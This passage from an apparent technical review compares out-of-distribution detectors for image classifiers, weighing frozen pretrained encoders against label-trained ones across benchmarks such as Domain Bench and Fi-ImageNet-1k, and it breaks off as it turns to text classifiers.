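If the batch contains a second image of the same new kind at 15.5, the first image's ball has a radius of 0.5 and contains no reference image. The first image's recall and coverage are then both 0, which is highly unusual for an ID image. If the first image is instead the only new one in the batch, and the nearest other test image is an ordinary one at 9.5, the radius grows to 5.5 and the ball contains the reference image at 10. Coverage rises to 1, the normal value, so the same image looks less suspicious.

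In this example, precision and density still detect the new image. But a near-OOD image may fall inside a reference ball, and then recall and coverage may be the only evidence that it is OOD. In a benchmark with thousands of images from one OOD dataset, such an image has many similar neighbours. When a deployed system receives a single odd image, that image has no such neighbours, and if the system must judge each input on arrival, it has no batch from which to compute a radius.

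Ganguly and colleagues accept that recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, which compares one set of images with another. They reply that this is usually not a problem because benchmarks and production systems draw inputs from a mixture of ID and OOD data. That is true of a system that processes large batches, but the mixture's composition still matters.

In their theoretical appendix, they try to justify the statistics with a different definition, in which the test image's radius is the distance to its k-th nearest reference image. The nearest reference image can never be farther than the k-th nearest, so this definition makes coverage 1 for every input, ID or OOD. Recall is also the same for every input (ignoring ties). They apply this reasoning to ID inputs but say that coverage is close to zero for OOD ones, which contradicts their definition. Anything useful that recall and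 coverage add must therefore come from the rest of the batch. The ablation varies the encoders but keeps all four statistics, so it can't show how much recall and coverage add.

### ReSCOPED and the effect of scale

A fairer test of frozen features scores each image separately. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, compare two such scores on the same encoders. One is a label-free Mahalanobis distance, which fits a single Gaussian to the features of all the ID images. The other is their own score, ReSCOPED:

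1. Pass the unlabelled ID images through the frozen encoder and keep their feature vectors z.
2. Train a small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, to remove noise from these vectors. It learns s(z), the gradient of the log-density of slightly noisy features, which shows in which direction and how steeply the density rises.
3. For each vector, compute T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z), where κ(z) = −Tr(∇s(z)) measures how sharply the log-density curves downwards around z.
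4. Estimate how often each value of T occurs among the ID images. A new image with a rare value counts as OOD.

For example, if the features are Gaussian with d independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. Typical vectors have a T close to 1, a vector at the centre has a T of 0, and vectors with half the usual standard deviation have a T of about 0.25. ReSCOPED is therefore a typicality test, and like other such tests, it can miss an unusual vector whose T is typical.

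The encoders are three sizes of DINOv3, which, like its predecessor DINOv2, was trained without labels. Each cell gives two AUROCs in percent, first for the label-free Mahalanobis distance and then for ReSCOPED. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| ID and OOD data | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
| ImageNet-200, SSB-Hard | 71.4 / 61.7 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
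| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 99.7 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 96.8 | 98.3 / 96.9 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that larger encoders improve detection and make the choice of score less important, and the first three rows support this. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two scores shrinks from 9.3 points with the small encoder to 0.5 with the large one. However, an encoder that is better at detecting new classes isn't necessarily better at detecting other unusual inputs. Both scores do slightly worse on house numbers (SVHN) with the large encoder than with the small one. With the base-sized encoder of the older DINOv2, the Mahalanobis distance detected CIFAR-100 with an AUROC of 95.2% but house numbers, which look far less like CIFAR-10, with only 82.9%.

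The features matter much more than the formula here. SCOPED, an earlier detector by the same authors, computed the same kind of ratio with a diffusion model trained on images, and its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Moving the calculation to the large encoder's features raised it to 96.9%. The plain Mahalanobis distance comes within a point of Forte on this pair without using any other test images, so Forte's success on CIFAR probably comes more from its encoders than from its use of a batch. On NINCO and SSB-Hard, both single-image scores stay well below Forte's figures, even though they were tested with only 200 known classes. Differences in encoders, ID data and the use of a batch could each explain part of that gap.

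### Does near-OOD detection still need fine-tuning?

Barkley and colleagues present their results as a reply to *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). That paper took transformers pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned all their weights on the labels of CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 95.5% with one network and 96.2% with another, up from a previous best of about 85%. Fort and colleagues scored about 96% when they sorted images from the two datasets themselves, so this test left little room for improvement.

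Fort and colleagues illustrate the role of fine-tuning with a plot of sunflowers, turtles and cars, with cars as the OOD class. Pretraining alone separated the three groups, but the cars got clearly abnormal scores only after fine-tuning. Their experiments with a few known outliers give stronger evidence than a plot of only three classes, because they compare frozen and fine-tuned versions of one network. For each version, they trained a linear classifier on the CIFAR-100 training images plus some labelled outliers from CIFAR-10. With one CIFAR-10 image per class, AUROC was 88.7% for the frozen network and 98.7% for the fine-tuned one. With 100 per class, it was 97.7% and 99.7%.

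The frozen features therefore contained most of the information needed to detect the outliers, but the detector needed examples of outliers to use it. After fine-tuning, the detector could find the outliers easily with almost no examples. Li and colleagues measured the same gap with their oracle on ImageNet.

ReSCOPED with the large DINOv3 encoder reaches 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with no fine-tuning, labels or outliers, so strong near-OOD detection doesn't require training on the ID labels. Such training may still help, because the frozen network misranks 5.7% of pairs while the best fine-tuned network from 2021, which is older and smaller, misranks 3.8%. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the frozen network reaches 96.9% and the fine-tuned one 98.5%. A direct test would fine-tune the large DINOv3 on the ID labels and compare it with the frozen version.

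Labels also contributed to the 2021 result before fine-tuning began. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned an early DINO network, which had been pretrained without labels, and compared it with a label-pretrained network whose training they stopped when it classified CIFAR-100 about as well. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 88.8% with the DINO network and 93.1% with the label-pretrained one, so label-free pretraining was clearly behind even when followed by fine-tuning with labels. DINOv3 appears to have made up most of that difference, at least for everyday objects.

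### New classes in narrow domains

Frozen encoders do less well on Domain Bench, where the nearest-neighbour score on frozen DINOv2 features had an average FPR95 of 0.9% for out-of-domain images but 79.7% for adjacent ones. The next table breaks these averages down by dataset, using the results of Yang, Kar and colleagues. It also includes a ResNet-50 that was fine-tuned on the labels and uses the same score. Each cell gives FPR95 for adjacent inputs, then for out-of-domain inputs. The averages exclude the rock dataset.

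| ID data | Frozen DINOv2, no labels | ResNet-50, fine-tuned on labels |
|---|---|---|
| Colon pathology | 67.4 / 0.0 | 40.0 / 13.2 |
| Satellite images | 69.1 / 0.3 | 48.4 / 31.3 |
| Food | 80.0 / 0.6 | 73.3 / 62.7 |
| Waste | 87.2 / 0.4 | 77.9 / 33.3 |
| Rocks | 91.9 / 6.6 | 77.3 / 61.8 |
| Kidney tissue | 89.3 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 31.6 |

The frozen encoder is better at detecting images from the wrong domain on every dataset here. Training on labels improves detection of new classes on five of the six, though on kidney tissue neither detector is much better than guessing.

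A frozen encoder probably does so well on CIFAR and so badly on these datasets because the differences between classes are smaller here. Two butterfly species may differ only in a few wing markings, and two playing cards in one symbol, but pretraining on varied pictures rewards an encoder mostly for detecting large differences. Unfamiliar subjects can't be the whole explanation, since butterflies and playing cards are common on the web and the frozen encoder was still close to chance on new classes of both.

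The encoder's size may also matter. Yang, Kar and colleagues used the small version of DINOv2, and on SSB-Hard, the small DINOv3 encoder scored 15 AUROC points lower than the large one with the Mahalanobis distance. A larger encoder might do considerably better on Domain Bench, so 79.7% is not necessarily a fixed limit of label-free detection. For now, the evidence of near-perfect label-free detection comes from benchmarks with broad, everyday classes.

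### Are captions labels under another name?

The captions used to train CLIP often name the object in the picture, and those captions provide much the same information as labels. This may be why CLIPN did well on cars and food and badly on faces. Captions are noisier than class labels and weren't written for the detection task, but the encoder still learns from them which differences people consider worth naming.

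Without CLIP, Forte's near-OOD AUROC on the vehicle test fell only from 91.2% to 88.7%, and its other two encoders learned from images alone. The DINOv3 results don't involve captions either. So even if captions count as labels, they don't fully explain the success of frozen encoders on broad benchmarks.

Zero-shot detectors depend on language more directly, since they compare each image with a list of words. MCM uses only the names of the known classes. Fort and colleagues had already tried adding the names of the outlier classes. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% on the same images with the same network.

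NegLabel, a detector from 2024, replaces the true outlier names with a large list of negative words that are not known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, write its score as

s(x) = Σ a(x, known names) / [Σ a(x, known names) + Σ a(x, negative words)],

where a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01) and cos(x, t) is the cosine similarity between the image's features and the word's. Suppose a photo of a fish called a Denison barb has a similarity of 0.25 to "electric ray", and nothing else on the list of known classes comes close. With only the known names, the detector is almost certain that the photo shows an electric ray. If the negative words include "Denison barb" with a similarity of 0.28, the score is 1/(1 + e³), or about 0.05, and the detector flags the photo. If the best negative word has a similarity of only 0.20, the score is 0.99 and the fish passes as an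 electric ray.

### A benchmark made from labelling mistakes

The Denison barb example comes from Fi-ImageNet-1k, where its original label was "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues built this benchmark in September 2026 from mistakes in ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had rechecked all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a valid class. Two annotators examined each of these using image search and AI-generated descriptions, and a third helped settle disagreements. They kept 655 images of 522 classes outside ImageNet-1K, returned 962 that did show one of its classes, and set aside 980 as ambiguous.

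Because both groups of images come from one collection, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style or image processing. The benchmark is also hard by design, since it includes only images that the people who first checked ImageNet's labels got wrong. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. So the failure rates are a poor estimate of how often a detector would miss ordinary new classes.

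FPR95 here is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. The best label-dependent detector, a linear classifier on the largest DINOv3 encoder with a relative Mahalanobis score, accepted 64.4%. The best fine-tuned classifier accepted 65.0%, but only 16.9% of NINCO images. With so few OOD images, each estimate is uncertain by up to about 4 points, so the two detectors are effectively tied.

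The next table gives FPR95 for zero-shot detectors with different word lists. SigLIP 2 is a newer model of the same kind as CLIP, and the last column averages over eight such models.

| Words compared with the image | SigLIP 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Known class names only | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Plus 5,000 dictionary words unlike the known classes | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Plus about 19,600 lookalikes suggested by a language model | 51.3 | 58.6 |
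| Plus the true names of the outliers | 6.0 | 13.8 |

The list of lookalikes came from GPT-5.4, which suggested 20 easily confused categories for each known class. A detector with this list beats the best label-dependent one by 13 points without any labelled ID images. However, the detector is hard to call label-free because the list, like class labels, shows which differences matter. For example, putting "Dutch shepherd" next to "German shepherd" shows that breed is the difference that matters.

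Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the features are good enough and that the vocabulary limits detection. The 6.0% does show that the features distinguish most of these outliers once someone supplies their names. But it may be somewhat optimistic, because the annotators kept only images they could confidently name, partly with the help of AI models. Like the oracle of Li and colleagues, it also depends on advance information about which outliers will arrive, information that no real detector has.

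Choosing the words means guessing what the OOD inputs will be, much like choosing a background model for a likelihood ratio. On plant photos from iNaturalist, the dictionary words gave an average FPR95 of 1.2%, while the lookalikes gave 40.4%. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, the lookalikes were better by 16 points. Combining the lists gave the lowest average over 13 other OOD datasets, by a small margin.

The benchmark also includes a detector that uses no labels or words, the nearest-neighbour score on frozen features. It accepted 76.0% of the outliers with DINOv2 and 84.0% with DINOv3. On the same DINOv3 features, similarity to the closest class mean accepted 67.5%. That score uses labels only to compute the means, so labels can help even when the encoder never learns from them. They don't always help. The plain Mahalanobis distance to the class means accepted 93.0%, and rescaling the feature vectors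 lowered that to 74.8%.

### Had the encoders already learned about the test images?

An OOD class can be absent from the ID data but present in the pretraining data. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had first learned the labels of ImageNet-21K, which surely cover CIFAR-10 classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The networks had therefore already learned to recognise these classes, even though the fine-tuning data didn't include them.

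Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that such overlap can make a large difference. They compare EVA02, a transformer trained on ImageNet-21K labels, with the largest DINOv3 encoder, which was pretrained without labels. On two outlier sets drawn from ImageNet-21K, the best score accepted fewer outliers with EVA02 than with DINOv3 (18.8% against 38.4% on ImageNet-OOD, and 18.0% against 30.6% on ImageNet-O). The rates were similar on NINCO (16.9% against 18.1%) and Fi-ImageNet-1k (65.0% against 64.4%).

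We would expect this pattern if EVA02 benefited from having learned the supposedly new classes. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models differ in other ways and EVA02 also led by 9 points on Species, which doesn't come from ImageNet-21K.

Encoders pretrained without labels may detect OOD images well only because they saw similar images during pretraining. Yang, Kar and colleagues tested this using frozen DINOv2, with colon pathology as ID and chest X-rays as OOD, two domains that they presume were missing from its pretraining data. The FPR95 was 0.1%, which they take as evidence that the encoder didn't just memorise familiar images. But the test is very easy because stained tissue is colourful and X-rays are grey. Even MSP had little trouble with this pair.

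If OOD means "outside the known classes", as it does for MCM, a test can fairly use OOD objects that also appear in the pretraining data. But a high AUROC on those objects may be a poor predictor of how well the model detects a new disease that no pretraining collection contains.

The bacterial DNA benchmark comes closer to that situation because it divides classes by year of discovery. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer on unlabelled sequences that included none of the post-2016 classes used as OOD test data, then fine-tuned it on the labels of the known classes. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose from 64.8% with an older network to 77.5%. Pretraining can evidently help with classes it never covered, though the result is well below the 95% or more that similar methods reach on CIFAR. An equivalent test for images could use car models or consumer products released after the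 encoder's pretraining data were collected.

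## When do labels help, and can one system use both kinds of features?

Several experiments had found that detectors do better when their encoders are trained with ID labels, but there was little theory about when to expect a benefit. In 2024, Du and colleagues developed a theory comparing an encoder trained on unlabelled ID images with one that also receives the labels, and derived a lower bound on how much the labels help.

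### Labels as links between images

The theory treats the training data as a graph whose points are altered copies of training images, such as crops. Without labels, the weight of the link between two copies is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces both, so copies of unrelated images have no link. Labels add a second kind of link, between copies of any two images in the same class. The constants φ_u and φ_l set the strength of the unlabelled and labelled links.

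Suppose the data consist of two cat photos, each with two equally likely copies. Without labels, two copies of the same photo have a link of ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8, and copies of different photos have none. If we label both photos "cat" and set both constants to 1, every pair gains ¼ × ¼ = 1/16. This raises the link to 3/16 for copies of the same photo and to 1/16 for copies of different photos.

The features come from the matrix of link weights, rescaled so that well-connected points don't dominate. Each eigenvector of this matrix has one entry per point, and in the leading eigenvectors, points with strong links between them have similar entries. The encoder's features are the first k eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

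In the example, one eigenvector has the same value for all four copies, and another has opposite signs for the two photos. Without labels, both eigenvalues are 1, and the two photos' features have a cosine similarity of 0. With labels, the second eigenvalue falls to ½ and the similarity rises to 1/3.

The matrix would be enormous for a real dataset, but Du and colleagues prove that a network can learn equivalent features by minimising a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity between linked copies and penalises similarity between random pairs. The training graph doesn't include OOD inputs, so the theory places them in the feature space according to their links with ID points.

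### What the bound predicts

Du and colleagues measure separability with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to tell ID features from OOD features. They define G as the amount by which labels lower an upper bound on the probe's error. In its simplified form, their result is

G ≥ [C φ_l / (N + M)] · [1 + ‖A_OI‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

Here N and M are the numbers of ID and OOD points, and C is a positive constant. A contains the unlabelled links among ID points, A_OI contains the links between OOD and ID points, and q records how strongly each ID point is connected to each class. The notation ‖·‖² means the sum of squared entries.

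The bound grows with ‖A_OI‖², so labels should help most when OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data. If the network is trained on two breeds of cat, a third breed has many links to the training images, and without labels its features may overlap with theirs. A dog has few such links and may be distinguishable even without labels. The bound also grows when the unlabelled links among the ID images are sparse, because labels then add more structure.

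Every factor in the formula is positive, so the formula implies that labels never make ID and OOD features harder to separate. The theory describes a different kind of training from the fine-tuning in Domain Bench, where labels made DINOv2 much worse at detecting images from other domains, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The theory's labelled encoder keeps all the unlabelled links, while ordinary fine-tuning has no loss term for them. The proof also uses the slope of the error at φ_l = 0, so strictly it covers only a small addition of label information.

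The theory also assumes that q lies in the span of the leading eigenvectors of the unlabelled graph, so a linear function of the label-free features can already recover each point's connection to each class. An encoder with label blindness fails this condition because its features contain no information about the classes. The bound therefore applies only when labels strengthen distinctions the encoder already makes. It doesn't measure how much labels help when they introduce new distinctions, which is where they might matter most.

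### Testing the prediction on CIFAR

Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with and without the label term, then trained a probe on 75% of each OOD dataset and tested it on the rest. Labels raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, from 85.9% to 89.0%. For house numbers (SVHN) it barely changed, from 99.96% to 99.97%.

These figures measure separability, since the probe learns from examples of the data it has to detect, as Li and colleagues' oracle did. In a second test, the probe learned from 300,000 random images instead. Labels then raised AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10, to 67.7%, and by about 6 points on far OOD. This setup is closer to practice, but the probe still needs a collection of outliers.

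The measurements match the theory's predictions better in direction than in size. The factor ‖A_OI‖² was 38% larger for CIFAR-10 than for house numbers, while the reduction in the probe's error was 0.08 against 0.00. Between epochs 40 and 240 of training, the unlabelled links among ID images became sparser and the reduction grew from 0.01 to 0.09. If N is the 50,000 training images, that change in sparsity raises the bound by only about 4%. This doesn't contradict the theory, because a lower bound can be far below the true value, but something outside the formula must explain most of the growth. In a small simulation with 120 ID points, the bound was much closer to the measured value, at 0.56 against 0.61 in the most strongly linked case.

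Du and colleagues also report results for an ordinary nearest-neighbour score, which needs no OOD examples. Each cell gives AUROC in percent, first without labels and then with them.

| OOD images | CIFAR-100 as ID | CIFAR-10 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 58.6 / 74.3 | 82.0 / 90.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 93.9 / 86.3 | 88.1 / 97.8 |
| Textures | 61.7 / 81.1 | 78.3 / 92.9 |
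| Places365 (scenes) | 70.7 / 85.3 | 86.9 / 92.7 |
| LSUN, resized | 57.9 / 85.9 | 85.9 / 92.8 |
| LSUN, cropped | 75.5 / 83.2 | 93.2 / 95.0 |

Labels help in 11 of the 12 cases, but it is no longer clear that they help more on near OOD than on far OOD. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the near-OOD gain is 15.7 points and the average far-OOD gain is 12.4. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the gains are 9.0 and 7.8. The largest gain, 28 points, is on resized LSUN scenes, which are far OOD, perhaps partly because the unlabelled detector left so much room for improvement there. A probe that learns from outliers can find a useful direction even if that direction has little effect on distances, whereas the nearest-neighbour score benefits when labels make such directions more prominent.

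Performance drops in only one case, by 7.5 points, when CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution data and house numbers are the OOD data. So labels can make a working detector worse on far OOD data even when training keeps a label-free term.

The unlabelled encoder was also a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the label-free detector CSI had reached an AUROC of 89.2% in 2020, close to the 90.9% achieved here with labels, and frozen DINOv3 features have since reached about 97%. The experiment is good evidence that labels improve this kind of training, but not that a detector needs them to reach a given AUROC.

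### Do better classifiers detect new classes better?

If labels help a detector by teaching it the classes, a network that learns them more accurately might detect new classes better. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found strong support for this. They trained three detectors on standard small benchmarks, in which the new classes are either held out from training or taken from a related dataset. Classification accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95.

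On ImageNet, they compared networks of many designs and chose new classes by their distance from the known ones in ImageNet's category hierarchy. The correlation was 0.88 for the new classes closest to the known ones and 0.63 for the most distant. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both groups.

They then tried to improve detection just by training better classifiers. With 20 classes of TinyImageNet as ID and the other 180 as OOD, MSP had a published AUROC of 57.7%. Longer training, stronger augmentation and softened labels raised it to 82.7%, and using the largest logit as the score instead raised it to 83.0%. The best of the more elaborate detectors they compared had reached 79.3%. Much of the apparent progress in this field may therefore have come from better-trained networks.

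Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A calibrated classifier is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, for example. More accurate networks may be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a more reliable sign of a new class. The last step is weak because calibration describes only predictions on ID inputs. A cat-and-dog classifier can be perfectly calibrated on cats and dogs and still be 99% confident that an airplane is a cat.

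Later evidence is less favourable. Krumpl and colleagues compared ResNet-50 models and found that the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 among models up to the accuracy of the standard recipe, −0.08 among more accurate models, and close to zero overall. Most of the less accurate models had been trained to resist adversarial images, so the positive correlation in that group mainly reflects one unusual kind of training. Krumpl and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

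Both findings can be right. The ResNets that Vaze and colleagues compared presumably differ mostly in depth, and a deeper network may learn richer features that help with both tasks. Krumpl and colleagues held depth constant, so their accuracy gains had to come from training recipes, some of which make the outputs for ID and OOD images overlap. Higher accuracy is therefore a poor reason to expect better detection unless we know what produced it.

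Part of the correlation also comes from how AUROC is computed. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) splits the ID test images into correctly classified and misclassified ones. For MSP, the median AUROC for separating misclassified ID images from OOD images was about 50%, no better than chance, regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

Suppose MSP's AUROC is 90% for correctly classified ID images and 50% for misclassified ones. A classifier with 60% accuracy then has an overall AUROC of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74%. At 95% accuracy, the overall AUROC rises to 88%, although the score is no better at separating either group from new classes. Higher accuracy alone can't easily explain the 25-point gain on TinyImageNet, because accuracy would have to rise by more than 60 points if the two groups' AUROCs stayed the same. Better training probably improved the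 scores there as well.

### When some labels are wrong

All these comparisons assume that the labels are correct. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested 20 detectors on 396 classifiers, many of them trained with real annotation mistakes. For CIFAR-10, they used three crowd-worker labels per image. The majority label was wrong for 9% of images, and the worst of the three labels was wrong for 40%. Even with 9% wrong, the median AUROC over all detectors and networks fell by more than 5%.

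The next table gives AUROC in percent for three scores. Clothing1M consists of product photos from shopping websites. Each figure is the median over seven OOD datasets for the best network trained on those labels. Choosing the best network makes the figures somewhat optimistic.

| ID data and share of wrong labels | MSP | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0% | 91.3 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
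| CIFAR-10, 9% | 85.2 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 17% | 85.1 | 87.7 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 82.5 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| Clothing1M, 0% | 77.6 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 66.0 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

MSP loses the most on clothing, while the two distance scores change little or improve. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that distances depend less on the classifier's prediction and more on what the ID images look like. The Mahalanobis score still uses labels to compute its class means, but a fair number of label errors has little effect on a mean if there are enough images. The researchers found that computing the means from the large training set with noisy labels worked better than using a small validation set with clean labels.

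Labels changed completely at random tended to do more damage than the same number of human mistakes. People usually confuse classes that look alike, so a network can learn to be unsure about only those classes, while random mistakes make it less confident about everything.

Label errors don't affect the AUROC of a label-free detector. The study had no detector whose encoder was trained without labels, so it doesn't show at what error rate discarding the labels would work better. Distance scores from the best networks in the table still did well on mostly far OOD data when 40% of the training labels were wrong. But when new classes closely resembled the known ones, as with bird species and aircraft models, adding 10% or 20% random label errors pushed AUROC towards 50%.

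### When only some images have labels

Du and colleagues compare having labels for every image with having none. Their loss could also handle a partly labelled dataset, because the unlabelled links use all the images and the class links need only the labelled ones. Zhou and colleagues designed STEP, published in 2021, for detection with limited labelled ID data.

A simpler way to use a small number of labels is to compute class means from a frozen encoder's features. Estimating a mean should take far fewer labelled images than training an encoder. Rozumnyi and colleagues got good results from class means, but they used the full labelled dataset, so their experiment doesn't show how few labels would be enough.

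### Training one encoder on both tasks

The labelled encoder in the experiments by Du and colleagues already combines two kinds of training. Its loss rewards similarity between images of the same class, with weight φ_l, and between copies of the same image, with weight φ_u. Other terms penalise similarity between random pairs, which stops the network from giving every image the same features.

The label-free part preserves differences within a class. In the example with two cat photos, setting φ_u to 0 reduces the second eigenvalue to 0 and gives the photos identical features, much as in neural collapse. With both constants at 1, their similarity is only 1/3, so an image that is unusual for a cat has a better chance of standing out.

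The right weight for each part probably depends on the data. Du and colleagues used φ_u = 0.5 and φ_l = 0.25 for CIFAR-10, and φ_u = 3 and φ_l = 0.0225 for CIFAR-100. Since the class links are summed over all the classes, they make up about 83% of the total link weight for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100. The experiments compare this joint loss with the label-free loss, but not with training on labels alone, so they don't measure what the label-free part contributes.

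Yang, Kar and colleagues doubt that joint training can prevent domain feature collapse. They argue that the right surrogate task depends on the domain. For example, learning to ignore rotation may be harmful if orientation matters for a diagnosis. They also argue that the supervised task usually dominates when the two tasks conflict. As evidence, they cite their ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which had an out-of-domain FPR95 of 32.9% with the nearest-neighbour score.

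That network is a poor test of the idea. Supervised contrastive learning treats all images with the same label as matches, so it has no separate task that rewards distinguishing them. The network also started from random weights, while the ResNet-50 it might be compared with was pretrained on ImageNet. A fair test would add a label-free loss to an ordinary classifier and change nothing else.

A stronger reason to expect joint training to fail on single-domain data is that a contrastive task encourages a network trained only on X-rays to encode the domain no more than diagnosis labels do. The network needs to train on images from outside the domain or start from an encoder that already has.

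### The domain filter

In December 2025, Yang, Kar and colleagues proposed a detector with two encoders. A frozen DINOv2 first checks whether an image belongs to the right domain, and a classifier trained on the labels then looks for new classes within it. The detector works as follows:

1. Pass the ID training images through the frozen DINOv2 and store their features.
2. For each training image, compute the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour. Set a threshold that 99% of the training images pass.
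3. Compute the same distance for a new image. If it exceeds the threshold, reject the image as OOD.
4. Otherwise, pass the image to the fine-tuned classifier and compute a label-based score, with its own threshold. Reject the image if this score is too abnormal.

This order uses each encoder for the task it does better. Averaging the two scores would be simpler. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that each detector's weakness would then reduce the benefit of the other's strength, but they report no test of averaging.

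The table gives average FPR95 in percent on Domain Bench without the rock dataset, first for adjacent inputs and then for out-of-domain ones. FPR95 counts wrongly flagged ID images, as in the earlier Domain Bench results.

| Second-stage score | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with filter | DINOv2, fine-tuned | DINOv2, fine-tuned, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4 / 25.8 | 64.3 / 2.5 | 61.9 / 25.4 | 65.2 / 3.2 |
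| Mahalanobis | 59.9 / 16.2 | 60.0 / 11.8 | 62.5 / 18.5 | 62.1 / 2.9 |
| ReAct | 71.9 / 47.7 | 72.3 / 4.1 | 64.2 / 36.4 | 64.3 / 3.7 |

With nearest-neighbour scoring on the ResNet-50, the filter removes nine-tenths of the out-of-domain error and leaves the adjacent figure at 64%. With the same score, the filter improved out-of-domain detection on all 11 datasets in all five random selections of classes. The fine-tuned DINOv2 shows that keeping a frozen copy of the original network alongside the fine-tuned one is enough to recover what was lost in fine-tuning.

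With the ResNet-50, the filtered detector had an out-of-domain FPR95 on food photos of 39.1% using the Mahalanobis score, against 2.3% using the nearest-neighbour score. This gap is strange because the filter runs first and should reject the same images whichever score follows it. One possible explanation is that the code merges the two stages into a single score in which very large Mahalanobis distances outweigh a rejection by the filter. If so, the 11.8% average understates how well the algorithm can perform with the Mahalanobis score.

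The filter's success is weaker evidence for the theory of domain feature collapse than Yang, Kar and colleagues claim, because the filter would help just as much if the classifier's features still contained the domain information but the score used it badly. On kidney tissue, for example, the Mahalanobis score had already recovered most of that information from the classifier. The practical improvement holds whichever explanation is right.

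### Rocks and false alarms

On the rock dataset, the filter lowered the out-of-domain FPR95 of the nearest-neighbour score only from 61.8% to 52.5%. The threshold is a likely cause. It was about 1.78 for rocks, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue and 1.08 for food, so an image had to be very unusual before the filter rejected it. The frozen features can't be the main problem, because DINOv2 used alone had an FPR95 of 6.6% on the same task.

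Yang, Kar and colleagues blame outliers in the training data, such as the marble countertop. The dataset has just over 2,000 photos, and they reserve some for testing, so the most unusual 1% may be no more than about a dozen. A few odd photos can then determine the threshold. Using the 50th neighbour probably makes this worse. If the training set contains 30 kitchen photos, the 50th neighbour of each must be some other kind of picture, however similar the kitchens are.

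A lower threshold rejects more out-of-domain images but also more ordinary ones. The next table shows this trade-off for the nearest-neighbour score with the ResNet-50. The last two columns give out-of-domain FPR95 in percent.

| Training images that pass | Expected false alarms from the filter | Average without rocks | Rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 2% | 2.2 | 27.9 |
| 99% | 1% | 2.5 | 52.5 |
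| 99.9% | 0.1% | 7.7 | 60.1 |

If new ID images resemble the training images, a filter that passes 99% of the training set will falsely reject about 1% of them, and adjusting the second stage cannot reverse those rejections. Suppose a laboratory processes 10,000 ordinary slides and sets the second stage to accept 95% of what it receives. The filter rejects about 100 slides and the second stage another 495, so 595 slides need a human check, compared with 500 if the second stage were used alone. The laboratory could return to about 500 by making the second stage accept 96%, but it would then miss more new diseases.

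The method also assumes that no ID image lies outside the domain, which is reasonable when the other domain is handwritten digits. But Forte's near-perfect separation of two collections of knee scans showed that a frozen encoder also responds to equipment and style. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the filter may reject scans that the classifier could label correctly. Those rejections are right under the broad definition of OOD, but a hospital that wants to detect only new diseases would have to add scans from the new machine to the reference set and recompute the threshold.

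## Does the same problem arise with text and language-model safety filters?

Text classifiers can fail in the same way as image classifiers, because training does little to make them respond to properties that don't help separate the known classes. Text inputs also range from a few words to many pages, and a longer text almost always has a lower likelihood. Many language tasks, such as translation and summarisation, have no classes, so there are no class probabilities from which to compute MSP. But a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so it can compute a likelihood for any text without using class labels.

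### When the source changes but the task does not

Li and colleagues tested label-based scores on BART, a language model trained as a classifier on the MultiNLI dataset. Each input is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. BART was right 96.3% of the time. With thresholds set to accept 95% of MultiNLI pairs, four scores (MSP, the largest logit, entropy and energy) also accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from another dataset, SNLI, which is no better than guessing. For a third dataset, QNLI, the main text reports an acceptance rate above 92%, but the detailed results list 82.6% to 88.4%.

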